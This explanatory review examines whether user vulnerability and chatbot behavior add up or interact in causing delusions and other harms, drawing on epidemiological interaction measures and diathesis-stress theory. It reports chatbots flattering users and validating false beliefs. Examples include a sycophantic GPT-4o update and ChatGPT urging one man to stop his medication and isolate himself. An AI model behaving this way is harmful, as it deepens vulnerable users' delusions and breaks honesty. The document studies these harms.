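# User vulnerability and model behavior in harm from conversational AI: do they add up or interact?

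## What are the two suspected causes of harm, and why does it matter how they combine?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and reply by predicting a likely continuation. People use them for work and homework, and many also talk to them about their troubles. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users had turned to a language model for help with their mental health. Clinicians, journalists and plaintiffs have described people who suffered serious psychological harm during long conversations with a chatbot.

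The reports concern four kinds of harm. Some users developed delusions, false beliefs that they held firmly despite contrary evidence, such as that the chatbot was conscious or had helped them make a world-changing discovery. Others went deeper into a suicidal crisis, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse chatbots of reinforcing suicidal thoughts. A third group became dependent on chatbots. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, distinguishes between functional dependence, where a person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot, and relational dependence, where a person prefers its company to that of family or friends. The mildest harm is a distorted belief that falls short of delusion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which talking to an overly agreeable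 chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and their confidence less warranted.

Nobody knows how often chatbots cause these harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. As Diel and colleagues note, the figure comes from the company's own classifiers. It also includes distressed users whether or not ChatGPT caused their distress.

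Press and clinicians often use the label "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusions or other psychotic symptoms appear or worsen in connection with chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that the label matches no existing diagnostic category, and that the reported cases feature delusions far more than hallucinations or disordered thinking, which are also symptoms of psychotic illness. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because he thinks the more common phrase implies that the AI caused the psychosis. Research on the subject is still thin. Of the 119 articles on chatbots and mental health harm that Diel and colleagues reviewed, seven dealt mainly with AI psychosis, and those seven offer mostly hypotheses.

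### User vulnerability

One suspected cause is user vulnerability, which here means any trait, state or circumstance of a user that raises the risk of psychological harm.

Traits last for years. They include a genetic predisposition to psychosis, the effects of childhood trauma, chronic illnesses such as bipolar disorder, and schizotypy, a personality pattern marked by odd beliefs and unusual perceptions. States are temporary, such as a week of bad sleep, intoxication, a spell of depression, or the first days of a manic episode. Circumstances are features of the person's situation, such as loneliness, a divorce, or the loss of a job. Most of these are among the risk factors that *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) carries over from decades of research on psychosis in general.

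The distinction matters in practice because a doctor may find a trait in a medical record, but states and circumstances barely appear there. Someone with no diagnosis can be temporarily vulnerable. Chatbot use can also contribute to a vulnerable state, for example when a person loses sleep by talking to a chatbot until four in the morning.

No one knows how much each factor matters for harm from chatbots. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, a 2026 paper on how AI behavior could shift human belief, people in reported cases often had a history of proneness to psychosis, unstable mood, isolation, insomnia or compulsive behavior online. Some early cases involved prescribed stimulants, or dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease. But no one has yet formally measured these risk factors in a population, and people who take such drugs may spend more or less time online than others.

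### Model behavior

The other suspected cause is model behavior, meaning what the chatbot says and how it says it. Two patterns come up repeatedly.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the facts or the user's interests. Some agreement is appropriate, as when a chatbot confirms a correct sum or acknowledges a user's grief. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Sycophancy becomes more dangerous when combined with language models' tendency to state fabrications with confidence, because the model can then invent evidence for a user's mistaken idea.

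Sycophancy comes partly from training on human approval. Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then on example conversations, and then on ratings. In the rating stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high predicted ratings. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* that users tend to like models that tell them they are great, so a developer can easily go too far in that direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, this happens if, among the answers the model already tends to give before the rating stage, those that endorse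 the user's belief have a higher average predicted rating than those that do not.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company believes that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it.

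It is hard to blame sycophancy on users' taste for flattery alone, though, since developers also choose the training text and example conversations. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at every training stage of three small open models, using three different tests. Before the rating stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. The rating stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models defer to a claim in the question even before they have any training as assistants, while the habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects arises in the later stages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred the more agreeable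 answer, but by modest margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was right. Commercial models may differ from the small open ones in these studies.

Sycophancy also varies with the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short user profile before the question, as a chatbot with a memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Two people who use the same chatbot may therefore see different behavior.

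The other pattern is relationship-seeking behavior, in which the model presents itself as a friend or partner, for example by claiming feelings or inviting attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) contrasts it with relationship-avoiding behavior and treats the two as ends of a scale that researchers can adjust inside the model. Either behavior can occur in any conversation, whether someone asks for a fact or for comfort. Approval training plausibly encourages relationship-seeking for the same reason it encourages sycophancy, which is that people enjoy warmth and rate it well. This remains an inference, because the training studies above measured agreement, not relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking and sycophancy do seem to be linked, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models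 to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

### Two cases, three readings

A New York Times article from 2025, *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*, describes two men whose cases show why the cause of harm is hard to identify.

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. The chatbot told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others, and within days he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He talked to it for up to 16 hours a day. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of other people, and he did. He and his mother both said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break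 with reality.

Alexander Taylor, 35, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March 2025 he began writing a novel with its help, and the conversations turned to whether AI is conscious. He fell in love with an entity in the chat that he called Juliet, and in April he became convinced that OpenAI had killed her. On April 25 he charged at police officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

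It is hard to attribute Torres's case to model behavior alone or Taylor's to vulnerability alone. Torres had just been through a hard breakup, felt fragile, and was taking several psychoactive drugs, so his state and circumstances made him vulnerable even without a psychiatric record. Taylor's diagnoses cannot alone explain why years of harmless use ended that spring. The conversations may have changed him, or a new episode of illness may have begun and changed the conversations.

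In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the Swedish psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue that people with psychosis have always built the media of their day into their delusions. Patients in earlier decades received personal messages from the radio, then television, then websites, and Carlbring and Andersson see a delusion about a chatbot as the same disorder with new content. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) made a related objection to the Torres story, writing that the evidence shows ChatGPT fed the man's delusions but does not show that it caused them. Sarma adds that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. One of his patients takes a great many showers when mania sets in, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. He thinks it unlikely, though he does not rule it out, that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability. Carlbring and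 Andersson do grant that chatbots answer back, unlike books and films, that they make it easier for someone to find a willing partner in a delusion, and that this "raises the stakes".

Those who blame model behavior point to people whose history doesn't seem to explain what happened. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, who began to use ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs. Seven months after he left hospital, he had no symptoms and held a full-time job. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe that he had made a great mathematical discovery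 with ChatGPT, told Michigan Public (2026) that he had no earlier mental health problems either. Those who blame the model argue that if a persuasive, tireless and flattering partner can do this to such people, it could mislead anyone. Theorists have also built a mathematical model of the delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn, and in this model even a perfectly rational user can be misled. Defenders of the older view, which blames user vulnerability, can answer that a first episode of mania by definition has no earlier one, and that a predisposition can go unnoticed until something brings it out.

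Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that harm arises from the interaction between user and chatbot, in a cycle that usually begins with ordinary use. The chatbot proves helpful, the user comes to trust it, and the conversation moves to personal or philosophical matters. Loneliness or stress lengthens the sessions. The user discloses odd ideas that a friend might have questioned, but the chatbot validates and elaborates on them. The user grows more convinced and withdraws from people who could have offered a correction. In this account, vulnerability and sycophancy both contribute to the harm, and each reinforces the other. Hudon and Stip reach a similar view using the diathesis-stress model, in which psychiatric disorder arises when a predisposition (the diathesis) meets a sufficient stressor. Hudon and Stip make no causal claims, and Olisaeloka and colleagues call their mechanism provisional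 and acknowledge that existing illness may be what leads people to use chatbots heavily.

### What hangs on the answer

Making a chatbot less sycophantic would have a different effect under each reading. If the illness comes first and the chatbot only shapes its content, the change would alter what people's delusions are about but prevent few of them. If model behavior can mislead anyone to about the same degree, the change would lower everyone's risk by a similar amount. If harm arises from the combination of vulnerability and model behavior, the change would help a small group a great deal and most users hardly at all.

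A developer, regulator or clinic has to decide whether to focus on changing the model for everyone or on protecting vulnerable users. Changing the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, doesn't require knowing who is at risk, but it also alters the product for the many people who like a warm chatbot and aren't harmed by it. Protecting vulnerable users could mean watching for very long or late-night sessions, prompting those users to take a break or sleep, and connecting people in crisis with human help, as Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend. These measures leave most users alone, but someone has to identify the vulnerable ones, and a check of psychiatric history would have missed both Torres and Østergaard's patient.

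Uneven risk can still justify safeguards for every user. Todd Essig, a psychologist who reviewed Torres's transcript for The New York Times, compared chatbots to cigarettes, which carry a warning for every smoker even though only some get cancer. Carlbring and Andersson insist that the illness is old, but they still want developers both to curb sycophancy in general and to detect early signs of psychosis in particular users. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about how much weight to give each approach, which depends on how much of the harm a change to the model would prevent, and in whom.

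## What exactly do "additive" and "interactive" mean?

Users fall into four groups, depending on whether they are vulnerable and whether the chatbot behaves harmfully toward them. Each group's risk is the share of its users who suffer a particular harm, such as a delusion, within a year. How much harm a change to the model would prevent, and in whom, depends on these four risks. Nobody has measured them for chatbots, so the example below uses invented numbers.

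| Invented cases per 100,000 users a year | Model behaves well | Model behaves harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| User is not vulnerable | 2 | 6 |
| User is vulnerable | 20 | 60 |

The 2 cases at the top left are the baseline risk, since some people develop delusions with neither cause present. Vulnerability alone adds 18 cases and harmful behavior alone adds 4. The two effects are additive if users with both causes have a risk of 2 + 18 + 4 = 24. Adding the two single-cause risks and subtracting the baseline gives the same figure, 20 + 6 − 2, because both risks include the baseline. The joint risk in the table is 60, which is 36 more than the additive prediction.

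Comparing along the rows also gives a difference of 36, because harmful behavior adds 40 cases among vulnerable users and 4 among the others. If model behavior added the same absolute risk for everyone, as the additive model assumes, the bottom-right number would be 24, and any higher number would fit the interactive model. If the chatbot only shaped the content of an illness that was coming anyway, the two numbers in each row would be equal, and model behavior would have no effect on risk to combine with the effect of vulnerability.

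### The answer depends on the scale

Researchers often compare risks by dividing rather than subtracting. Relative to the baseline of 2, vulnerability alone multiplies the risk by 10, harmful behavior alone by 3, and the two together by 30. On this multiplicative scale, two causes do not interact if the joint ratio equals the product of the separate ratios. Since 10 × 3 = 30, the example contains no interaction on this scale. Harmful behavior triples the risk for both groups, from 2 to 6 for users who are not vulnerable and from 20 to 60 for those who are.

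So one researcher could correctly report from this table that vulnerability and model behavior interact strongly, and another could correctly report that they do not interact. The epidemiologists VanderWeele and Knol explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) that if both causes have an effect and do not interact on one scale, they must interact on the other. If the joint risk were 24, for example, the effects would be exactly additive, but the joint risk ratio would be 12 rather than the 30 expected if the effects multiplied. For any joint risk between 24 and 60, the joint effect is more than the sum of the separate effects but less than their product, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale.

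Real data can fall between the additive and multiplicative predictions. In a lung cancer study that VanderWeele and Knol cite, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, and 4.5% for those with both. Additivity predicts about 1.5% for the last group, and multiplication about 5.8%.

Whether user vulnerability and model behavior interact therefore depends on the scale. Finding that two causes interact on some scale shows only that both have an effect, and VanderWeele's lecture *Interaction Analysis* (2023) calls this finding "relatively uninteresting". The data can't determine which scale is right. According to *Interaction in Theory and in Practice* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023), the choice has to come from the purpose of the study and from beliefs about how the causes work, and epidemiologists still argue about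 the second.

Studies of chatbots also use "interaction" in other senses. For example, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports an interaction between users' psychiatric vulnerability and what they want from the conversation. Both are features of the user, and the outcome is how badly the chatbot behaves, so the finding doesn't fit the table above. From here on, "additive" and "interactive" always refer to the absolute risk of harm to the user.

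### Measuring the excess

Researchers often know the risk ratios but not the risks themselves. In a case-control study, they recruit people who have suffered a harm and a comparison group who have not, and compare how common each suspected cause is in the two groups. Because the researchers choose the size of each group, they can't tell from the study how many users per 100,000 come to harm. They can still estimate the risk ratios if the harm is rare. This is a likely design for studying chatbot harm, where nobody knows the baseline risk.

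Three measures express the excess over additivity using only risk ratios. Let V be the risk ratio for vulnerability only, M the ratio for harmful model behavior only, and J the ratio for both together, so V = 10, M = 3 and J = 30.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | If effects are additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) | J − V − M + 1 | 30 − 10 − 3 + 1 = 18 | 0 |
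| Attributable proportion | RERI / J | 18 / 30 = 0.6 | 0 |
| Synergy index | (J − 1) / ((V − 1) + (M − 1)) | 29 / 11 ≈ 2.6 | 1 |

RERI expresses the excess in multiples of the baseline risk. With a baseline of 2 per 100,000, the excess of 36 cases gives an RERI of 18. The attributable proportion is the share of the joint risk that comes from the interaction, here 36 cases out of 60. The synergy index divides the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects. Together the two causes add 58 cases to the baseline, and separately they would add 22, so the index is about 2.6.

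The sign of RERI is more trustworthy than its size. VanderWeele and Knol give an invented example in which the interaction adds two percentage points of risk among both men and women, but RERI is 1 for the men and 2 for the women, because the women's baseline risk is half as high. A larger RERI among teenagers than among adults would not prove that the interaction harms teenagers more. The synergy index becomes hard to interpret when one of the factors lowers risk.

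Vulnerability and sycophancy both come in degrees, so all three measures also depend on which levels researchers compare. Changing the levels can change the size of the interaction and even its sign. The measures can also mislead if vulnerable users receive worse behavior than others. The column for harmful behavior might then contain mild flattery for most users and elaborate fantasies for the vulnerable ones, and the table could show a large excess even if any given behavior affected both groups equally.

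### Why public health decisions use the additive scale

VanderWeele and Knol make the case with a drug in short supply. The drug raises the recovery rate from 2% to 5% among patients with one genotype, and from 4% to 10% among patients with another. Both rates rise by a factor of 2.5, so the ratios can't be used to choose between the groups. But 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. If the drug raised the second group's recovery rate to only 9%, the ratio would be higher in the first group, but 100 doses would still cure more extra people in the second, five rather than three. Similarly, in the invented chatbot example, the ratio is 3 for both groups, but improving the model's behavior would prevent ten times as many cases per 100,000 vulnerable users as per 100,000 others.

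A gene variant called factor V Leiden makes dangerous blood clots roughly seven times as likely, and contraceptive pills multiply the risk by about the same ratio in women with and without it. The pill therefore raises carriers' absolute risk much more than other women's. Someone who hears that the gene and the pill "do not interact" might wrongly conclude that carriers can ignore the gene when they decide whether to take the pill. Similarly, a finding that sycophancy raises every chatbot user's risk by the same ratio could easily be misread as a reason to treat all users alike.

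Knol and VanderWeele wrote in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (2012) that epidemiologists had broadly agreed for more than 30 years that the additive scale is the right one for judging public health importance. Yet in a random sample of 75 studies from five leading journals, only one gave any measure of additive interaction. The reason is probably convenience. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds, and standard software prints the multiplicative measure automatically.

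*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) shows how this habit can mislead. In its simulated example, a mentoring program reduced the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The interaction term in the logistic regression suggests that the program worked better for remote workers, yet it prevented about four times as many resignations per hundred employees on site as per hundred remote workers. If a study of chatbot harm reports "no significant interaction" from a logistic regression, that result is not by itself evidence against the interactive model.

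Ratios have the advantage that they seem to vary less between studies, so they may carry over better to a new population. One review of 125 meta-analyses found statistically significant variation between studies in 47% of them using absolute differences and in 35% using odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol are unsure whether this reflects how causes work or only the power of the statistical tests. They advise researchers to report results on both scales.

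### Whom to protect and what to change

Even on a single scale, "the effect is larger in vulnerable users" can refer to effect modification or causal interaction. Effect modification means that the effect of model behavior differs between groups of users. Causal interaction means that changing both user vulnerability and model behavior has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, shows that either can occur without the other.

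Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a plain chatbot and find that sycophancy does more harm to lonely participants. Because the assignment was random, they can conclude that the sycophantic chatbot caused more harm in that group, which is effect modification. But the researchers didn't randomly assign loneliness, so something else might explain why these participants were more susceptible. Perhaps they were more often depressed, and the depression made them susceptible. In that case, finding them company without relieving the depression would not protect them. VanderWeele's example is a drug that works better in people with a certain hair color because hair color is associated with a gene that affects how well the drug works, so dyeing someone's hair would not make the drug work better.

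A developer who wants to know which users need extra protection needs only evidence of effect modification. Loneliness would be a useful warning sign even if it did not cause any of the harm. A clinic that hopes to make a patient's chatbot use safer by treating insomnia needs evidence of causal interaction. Researchers then have to rule out other explanations for the links that both model behavior and insomnia have with harm, and randomly assigning users to chatbots does this only for model behavior. The diathesis-stress account is also causal, since it holds that the predisposition itself contributes to the illness. A trial that finds larger effects in a vulnerable group supports the account but does not establish it.

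Causal interaction can also occur without effect modification, but only if a third factor cancels out the difference between the groups. VanderWeele thinks exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, though partial cancellation could make a strong interaction look weak.

### People who come to harm only when both causes are present

The interactive model is attractive partly because it suggests that some people harmed by the two causes together would have been fine with either one alone. Under certain assumptions, researchers can use the four risks to prove that such people exist, even though nobody can observe the same person in all four situations.

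In the invented example, 60 of every 100,000 vulnerable users who meet harmful behavior come to harm. At most 20 of them would have come to harm through vulnerability alone, since 20 per 100,000 is the total risk for vulnerable users whose chatbot behaves well. At most 6 would have come to harm through model behavior alone, and at most 2 with neither cause. Even if these are all different people, they add up to only 28, so at least 32 of the 60 must have come to harm only because both causes were present.

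This argument assumes that the four groups are alike in everything else that affects the risk, so that each shows what would have happened to the others. The result is stronger if we also assume that neither cause ever protects anyone. The 2 people who would come to harm in any case are then also among the 20 and among the 6, so the three groups contain at most 24 people, and the minimum rises to 36, the full excess over additivity. Any RERI above 0 then proves that some people need both causes. RERI must exceed 1 if we can make this assumption about only one of the causes, and 2 if we can make it about neither. Data on real diseases sometimes meet the strictest threshold. In a study of diarrhea, infection with rotavirus multiplied the risk by 2.6, the parasite Giardia by 1.1, and both together by 10.7. RERI was about 8, and its whole confidence interval lay above 2.

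The assumption that a cause never protects anyone is plausible for smoking and lung cancer but doubtful for chatbots. The same warm, agreeable replies that draw one person into dependence might help another through a bad night. VanderWeele's lecture includes an imaginary population in which nobody needs both causes to fall ill, yet the RERI is 0.75 because one of the factors protects some people. A small positive RERI for chatbot harm would therefore be weak evidence that anyone needs both causes to be harmed.

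Such people can also exist when the effects are exactly additive. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine a population of two. One person falls ill if exposed to either cause or both, and the other only if exposed to both. The risk is zero with neither cause, one half with either alone, and one with both, which is additive because the two people offset each other. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects only when people who fall ill only from both causes outnumber those who fall ill from either.

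Cases that need both causes also make it impossible to divide the blame into shares. Of the 60 cases in the example, better model behavior would prevent 40, and removing the vulnerability would prevent 54. These add up to 94, more than the total of 60, because the sum counts cases that need both causes twice. Pearce and Greenland find the same with smoking and asbestos. In a case like Alexander Taylor's, it could be true both that he would have been well without his illness and that he would have been well without the chatbot.

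We can infer much less about mechanism from the four risks. VanderWeele and Knol describe a cancer that develops in two independent stages, with one cause acting on each, and the same reasoning works for delusions. Suppose an odd idea must first occur to someone and then harden into a conviction. Each year such an idea occurs to 1 in 1,000 ordinary users and 1 in 100 vulnerable ones. It hardens in 2% of them if the chatbot behaves well and in 6% if it flatters. These rates produce exactly the risks in the invented table, including the excess of 36, even though flattery has the same effect on everyone who has the idea. Other mechanisms also produce an excess, such as a threshold for illness that flattery pushes people over only if their liability is already high. The interactive model can therefore be right about who comes to harm even if vulnerable people don't respond to flattery in any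 special way.

### Rating scales that run out of room

Psychotic episodes are too rare for most experiments to count, so researchers usually measure symptoms or beliefs on a rating scale. VanderWeele and Knol point out that the argument for the additive scale is weaker for such ratings, because there are no cases to prevent. The lowest and highest possible ratings can also distort the comparison between groups.

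Imagine a questionnaire that measures belief in a false idea from 0 to 10, and a chatbot that strengthens the belief by three points in everyone. Users who are not vulnerable go from 3 to 6. Vulnerable users start at 9 and would reach 12, but the questionnaire stops at 10, so their score rises by only one point. Researchers would conclude that the chatbot affects vulnerable users less. They would get the same result if the chatbot had strengthened vulnerable users' belief by six points, twice as much as everyone else's.

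A floor creates the opposite error. On a questionnaire about severe symptoms, most healthy people score 0, whether they feel very well or just all right. A chatbot could make them noticeably worse without raising their scores, while the same deterioration would raise the scores of people who already have some symptoms. The data would look like an extreme form of the interactive model, in which only vulnerable people are harmed.

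Rohrer and Arslan demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which a predictor had the same effect in two groups. An ordinary regression found a false interaction when they cut off the scores at a ceiling, and again when they sorted the scores into a few ordered categories, like the answers on a typical questionnaire. Both interactions disappeared when they used statistical models that allow for a cut-off or for ordered categories. A grouping factor that strongly affects the score itself, as vulnerability to psychological harm does, makes the distortion worse because it pushes one group toward the end of the scale.

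Experimental psychologists have run into this. When people watch a rapid series of images for two targets, they often miss the second, and researchers disagreed about whether a harder first target makes this worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviews the experiments. The scores converged near the 100% limit in every experiment that had found such an interaction, while the curves stayed roughly parallel in those that had not.

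Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that their conclusions about interactions depend on how a score corresponds to the quantity it measures, which can't be observed directly. Stretching or compressing the scale can remove many interactions, but not one in which the effect changes direction. If a very warm chatbot relieved distress in most users but increased it in people prone to psychosis, the interaction would appear on any scale that could record both changes.

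## What do diathesis-stress models predict, and how have they fared in psychiatry?

Psychiatrists and psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about how predisposition and experience combine in mental illness. The best-known theories are called diathesis-stress, or stress-vulnerability, models. They agree that both factors matter but disagree about what happens to a person who has only one of them, so they predict different values for the four risks.

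### No illness without the predisposition

The strictest diathesis-stress model is also one of the oldest. In *Schizotaxia, Schizotypy, Schizophrenia*, Meehl (1962) asked his fellow psychologists how they would find a person with schizophrenia if they had to bet $1,000 on being right and could use no fact about the person's behavior. The only rule he knew that gave better than even odds was to look for someone whose identical twin had the illness. Knowing a person's upbringing or social class helped only a little.

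Meehl concluded that an inherited defect in how nerve cells work is necessary for schizophrenia but not sufficient. In his view, everyone with the defect develops some oddities of thought and a distrust of other people, but most never fall ill. A minority do, for example because they also inherited a tendency to anxiety or had a hostile and inconsistent mother. (Psychiatry has since dropped the idea that mothers cause schizophrenia.) He thought a person without the defect might become neurotic under the same pressures but could never develop schizophrenia.

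Applied to chatbots, this version predicts that users who are not vulnerable would not become psychotic, however much a chatbot flattered them. Karthik Sarma holds a slightly weaker view, that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability.

Even if only predisposed users can develop delusions through a chatbot, the chatbot may still be to blame, as Meehl's own analogy shows. He imagined a society obsessed with fine distinctions of color, where misusing a color word is taboo and mothers are ashamed of children who learn colors slowly. Some color-blind people there develop a "color psychosis". The gene for color blindness separates the patients from everyone else, so Meehl calls it the specific cause. But if that society stopped caring about colors, nobody would develop color psychosis, however many people were color-blind. Similarly, a better-behaved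 chatbot might prevent all the delusions that predisposed users would otherwise develop through it.

The necessary-cause version is hard to refute because its defenders can attribute a breakdown in anyone without a psychiatric history, such as Eugene Torres, to a hidden predisposition. Meehl recognized this problem and thought the most important task for research was to find reliable signs of the predisposition in people who had never been ill. As long as the harm is the only evidence of the predisposition, nobody can test the claim that only predisposed users come to harm.

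### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed a looser model in 1977, in which everyone is vulnerable to schizophrenia to some degree and an episode begins when stress exceeds what the person can cope with. The stress needed can range from a minor upset for a very vulnerable person to a catastrophe for a hardy one. Later refinements, which Hudon and Stip draw on, add that chronic stress can lower the threshold for symptoms.

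In 1991, Scott Monroe and Anne Simons examined diathesis-stress theories of depression and found that the name covers several different models. In some, predisposition and stress add up, so more of one makes up for less of the other. In others, stress activates a predisposition that would otherwise stay dormant.

Diathesis-stress models in which the factors add up do not predict additive risks if illness begins at a threshold. Suppose every user has a liability to psychosis, a single number that combines everything pushing them toward it. Among users who are neither vulnerable nor exposed to harmful model behavior, liability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose liability exceeds 3 develops the disorder. Vulnerability adds 1 to a person's liability, and harmful model behavior adds 0.5 whether or not the person is vulnerable.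 Each group's risk is then the area under the bell curve beyond the distance from the group's average liability to the threshold.

| Group | Added liability | Distance from group average to threshold | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 0 | 3 | 0.13% |
| Harmful behavior only | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Vulnerability only | 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Both causes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% |

Adding the risks would give the last group a risk of about 2.8%, and multiplying the risk ratios would give about 10.5%. The actual figure was 6.7%, well above the additive prediction and below the multiplicative one.

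The excess over 2.8% comes from the shape of the bell curve. Harmful behavior pushes everyone 0.5 closer to the threshold, so it makes people ill only if they were already within 0.5 of it. About 0.5% of users who are not vulnerable are in that range, because it lies in the thin tail of their curve. Vulnerability moves the whole curve closer to the threshold, which puts about 4.4% of vulnerable users in the range. The same push therefore causes nine times as many cases among vulnerable users as among an equal number of others.

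The pattern reverses when the risks are compared as ratios. Harmful behavior multiplies the risk by 4.6 for users who are not vulnerable, but by only 2.9 for vulnerable users. A logistic regression on these data would give a negative interaction, with an odds ratio of about 0.67.

The dispute over whether the two causes add up or interact is therefore partly about scale, since causes can add up in liability and still interact in risk. Researchers disagree about mechanism only if one of them thinks the same behavior raises liability more in vulnerable users. *A validation of the diathesis-stress model for depression in Generation Scotland* includes this stronger claim in its definition of the model, in which stress raises the liability of predisposed people beyond the sum of the two effects. If harmful behavior added 1 rather than 0.5 to vulnerable users' liability, their joint risk would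 be 15.9%, which is more than even multiplication predicts. But nobody can observe liability directly, so inferring this larger increase from a high joint risk depends on the assumed bell curve.

The size of the excess also depends on how rare the harm is. If the threshold is lowered from 3 to 0.5, to represent something mild like a slightly distorted belief, 31% of users have the harm with neither cause present. The same two pushes then produce a joint risk of 84%, a little below the 88% that additivity predicts. An experiment on mild harms could thus find no excess even if the same causes, combining in the same way, produced a large excess for psychosis.

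### Sensitive to good conditions as well as bad

Diathesis-stress models treat a predisposition only as a weakness. Jay Belsky and Michael Pluess argued in 2009 that many people whom psychologists call vulnerable are better described as sensitive, because bad conditions harm them more than they harm other people, and good conditions help them more. They called this differential susceptibility.

In a hypothetical study, researchers rate users' distress from 0 to 10 after a month with one of three chatbots. With a neutral chatbot, sensitive users and others both average 5. Sensitive users average 8 with a harmful chatbot and 2 with a good one, while the others average 6 and 4. If we plot distress against the quality of the chatbot, the lines for the two groups cross. In a diathesis-stress model, the gap between the lines widens as conditions get worse, but the vulnerable group never does better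 than the other.

A study that compares only harmful and neutral chatbots can't distinguish diathesis-stress from differential susceptibility, because both models make the same prediction over that range. The study also needs a chatbot that benefits people. The distinction matters because, if differential susceptibility is right, keeping sensitive users away from chatbots would deprive the people who stand to gain most from a good one.

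The evidence from depression research is only suggestive. *The predictive value of polygenic risk scores for depression* (Illius, Eder and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 studies of genetic risk and environment, few of which considered protective experiences. In one analysis of 35,633 British adults, genetic risk interacted with having felt loved as a child in predicting the age at which depression began, but not with childhood trauma. This looks like extra sensitivity to good conditions alone, which psychologists call vantage sensitivity, but it could also be read as diathesis-stress because feeling unloved is a bad condition.

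### The serotonin transporter gene

In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues published what looked like direct evidence for diathesis-stress. They followed 847 New Zealanders and studied their gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. The gene has a short and a long version, and the short one seems to yield less of the protein. According to *Depression research*, the team found that people with the short version were more susceptible to depression after stresses such as a job loss or a divorce.

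The finding became one of the most cited in psychiatric genetics, and dozens of teams tried to repeat it. Meta-analyses of their results disagreed. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* lists two early ones, of 5 and 14 studies, that found no interaction. A later one of 81 studies found strong statistical evidence for an interaction, and another, with 51,449 participants, estimated the interaction's odds ratio at 1.18, where 1 would mean no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

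Combining published studies can mislead if journals are more likely to publish positive results. Among studies of interactions between single genes and environments published from 2000 to 2009, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The median study had 345 participants, far too few to detect the small effects that individual gene variants usually have.

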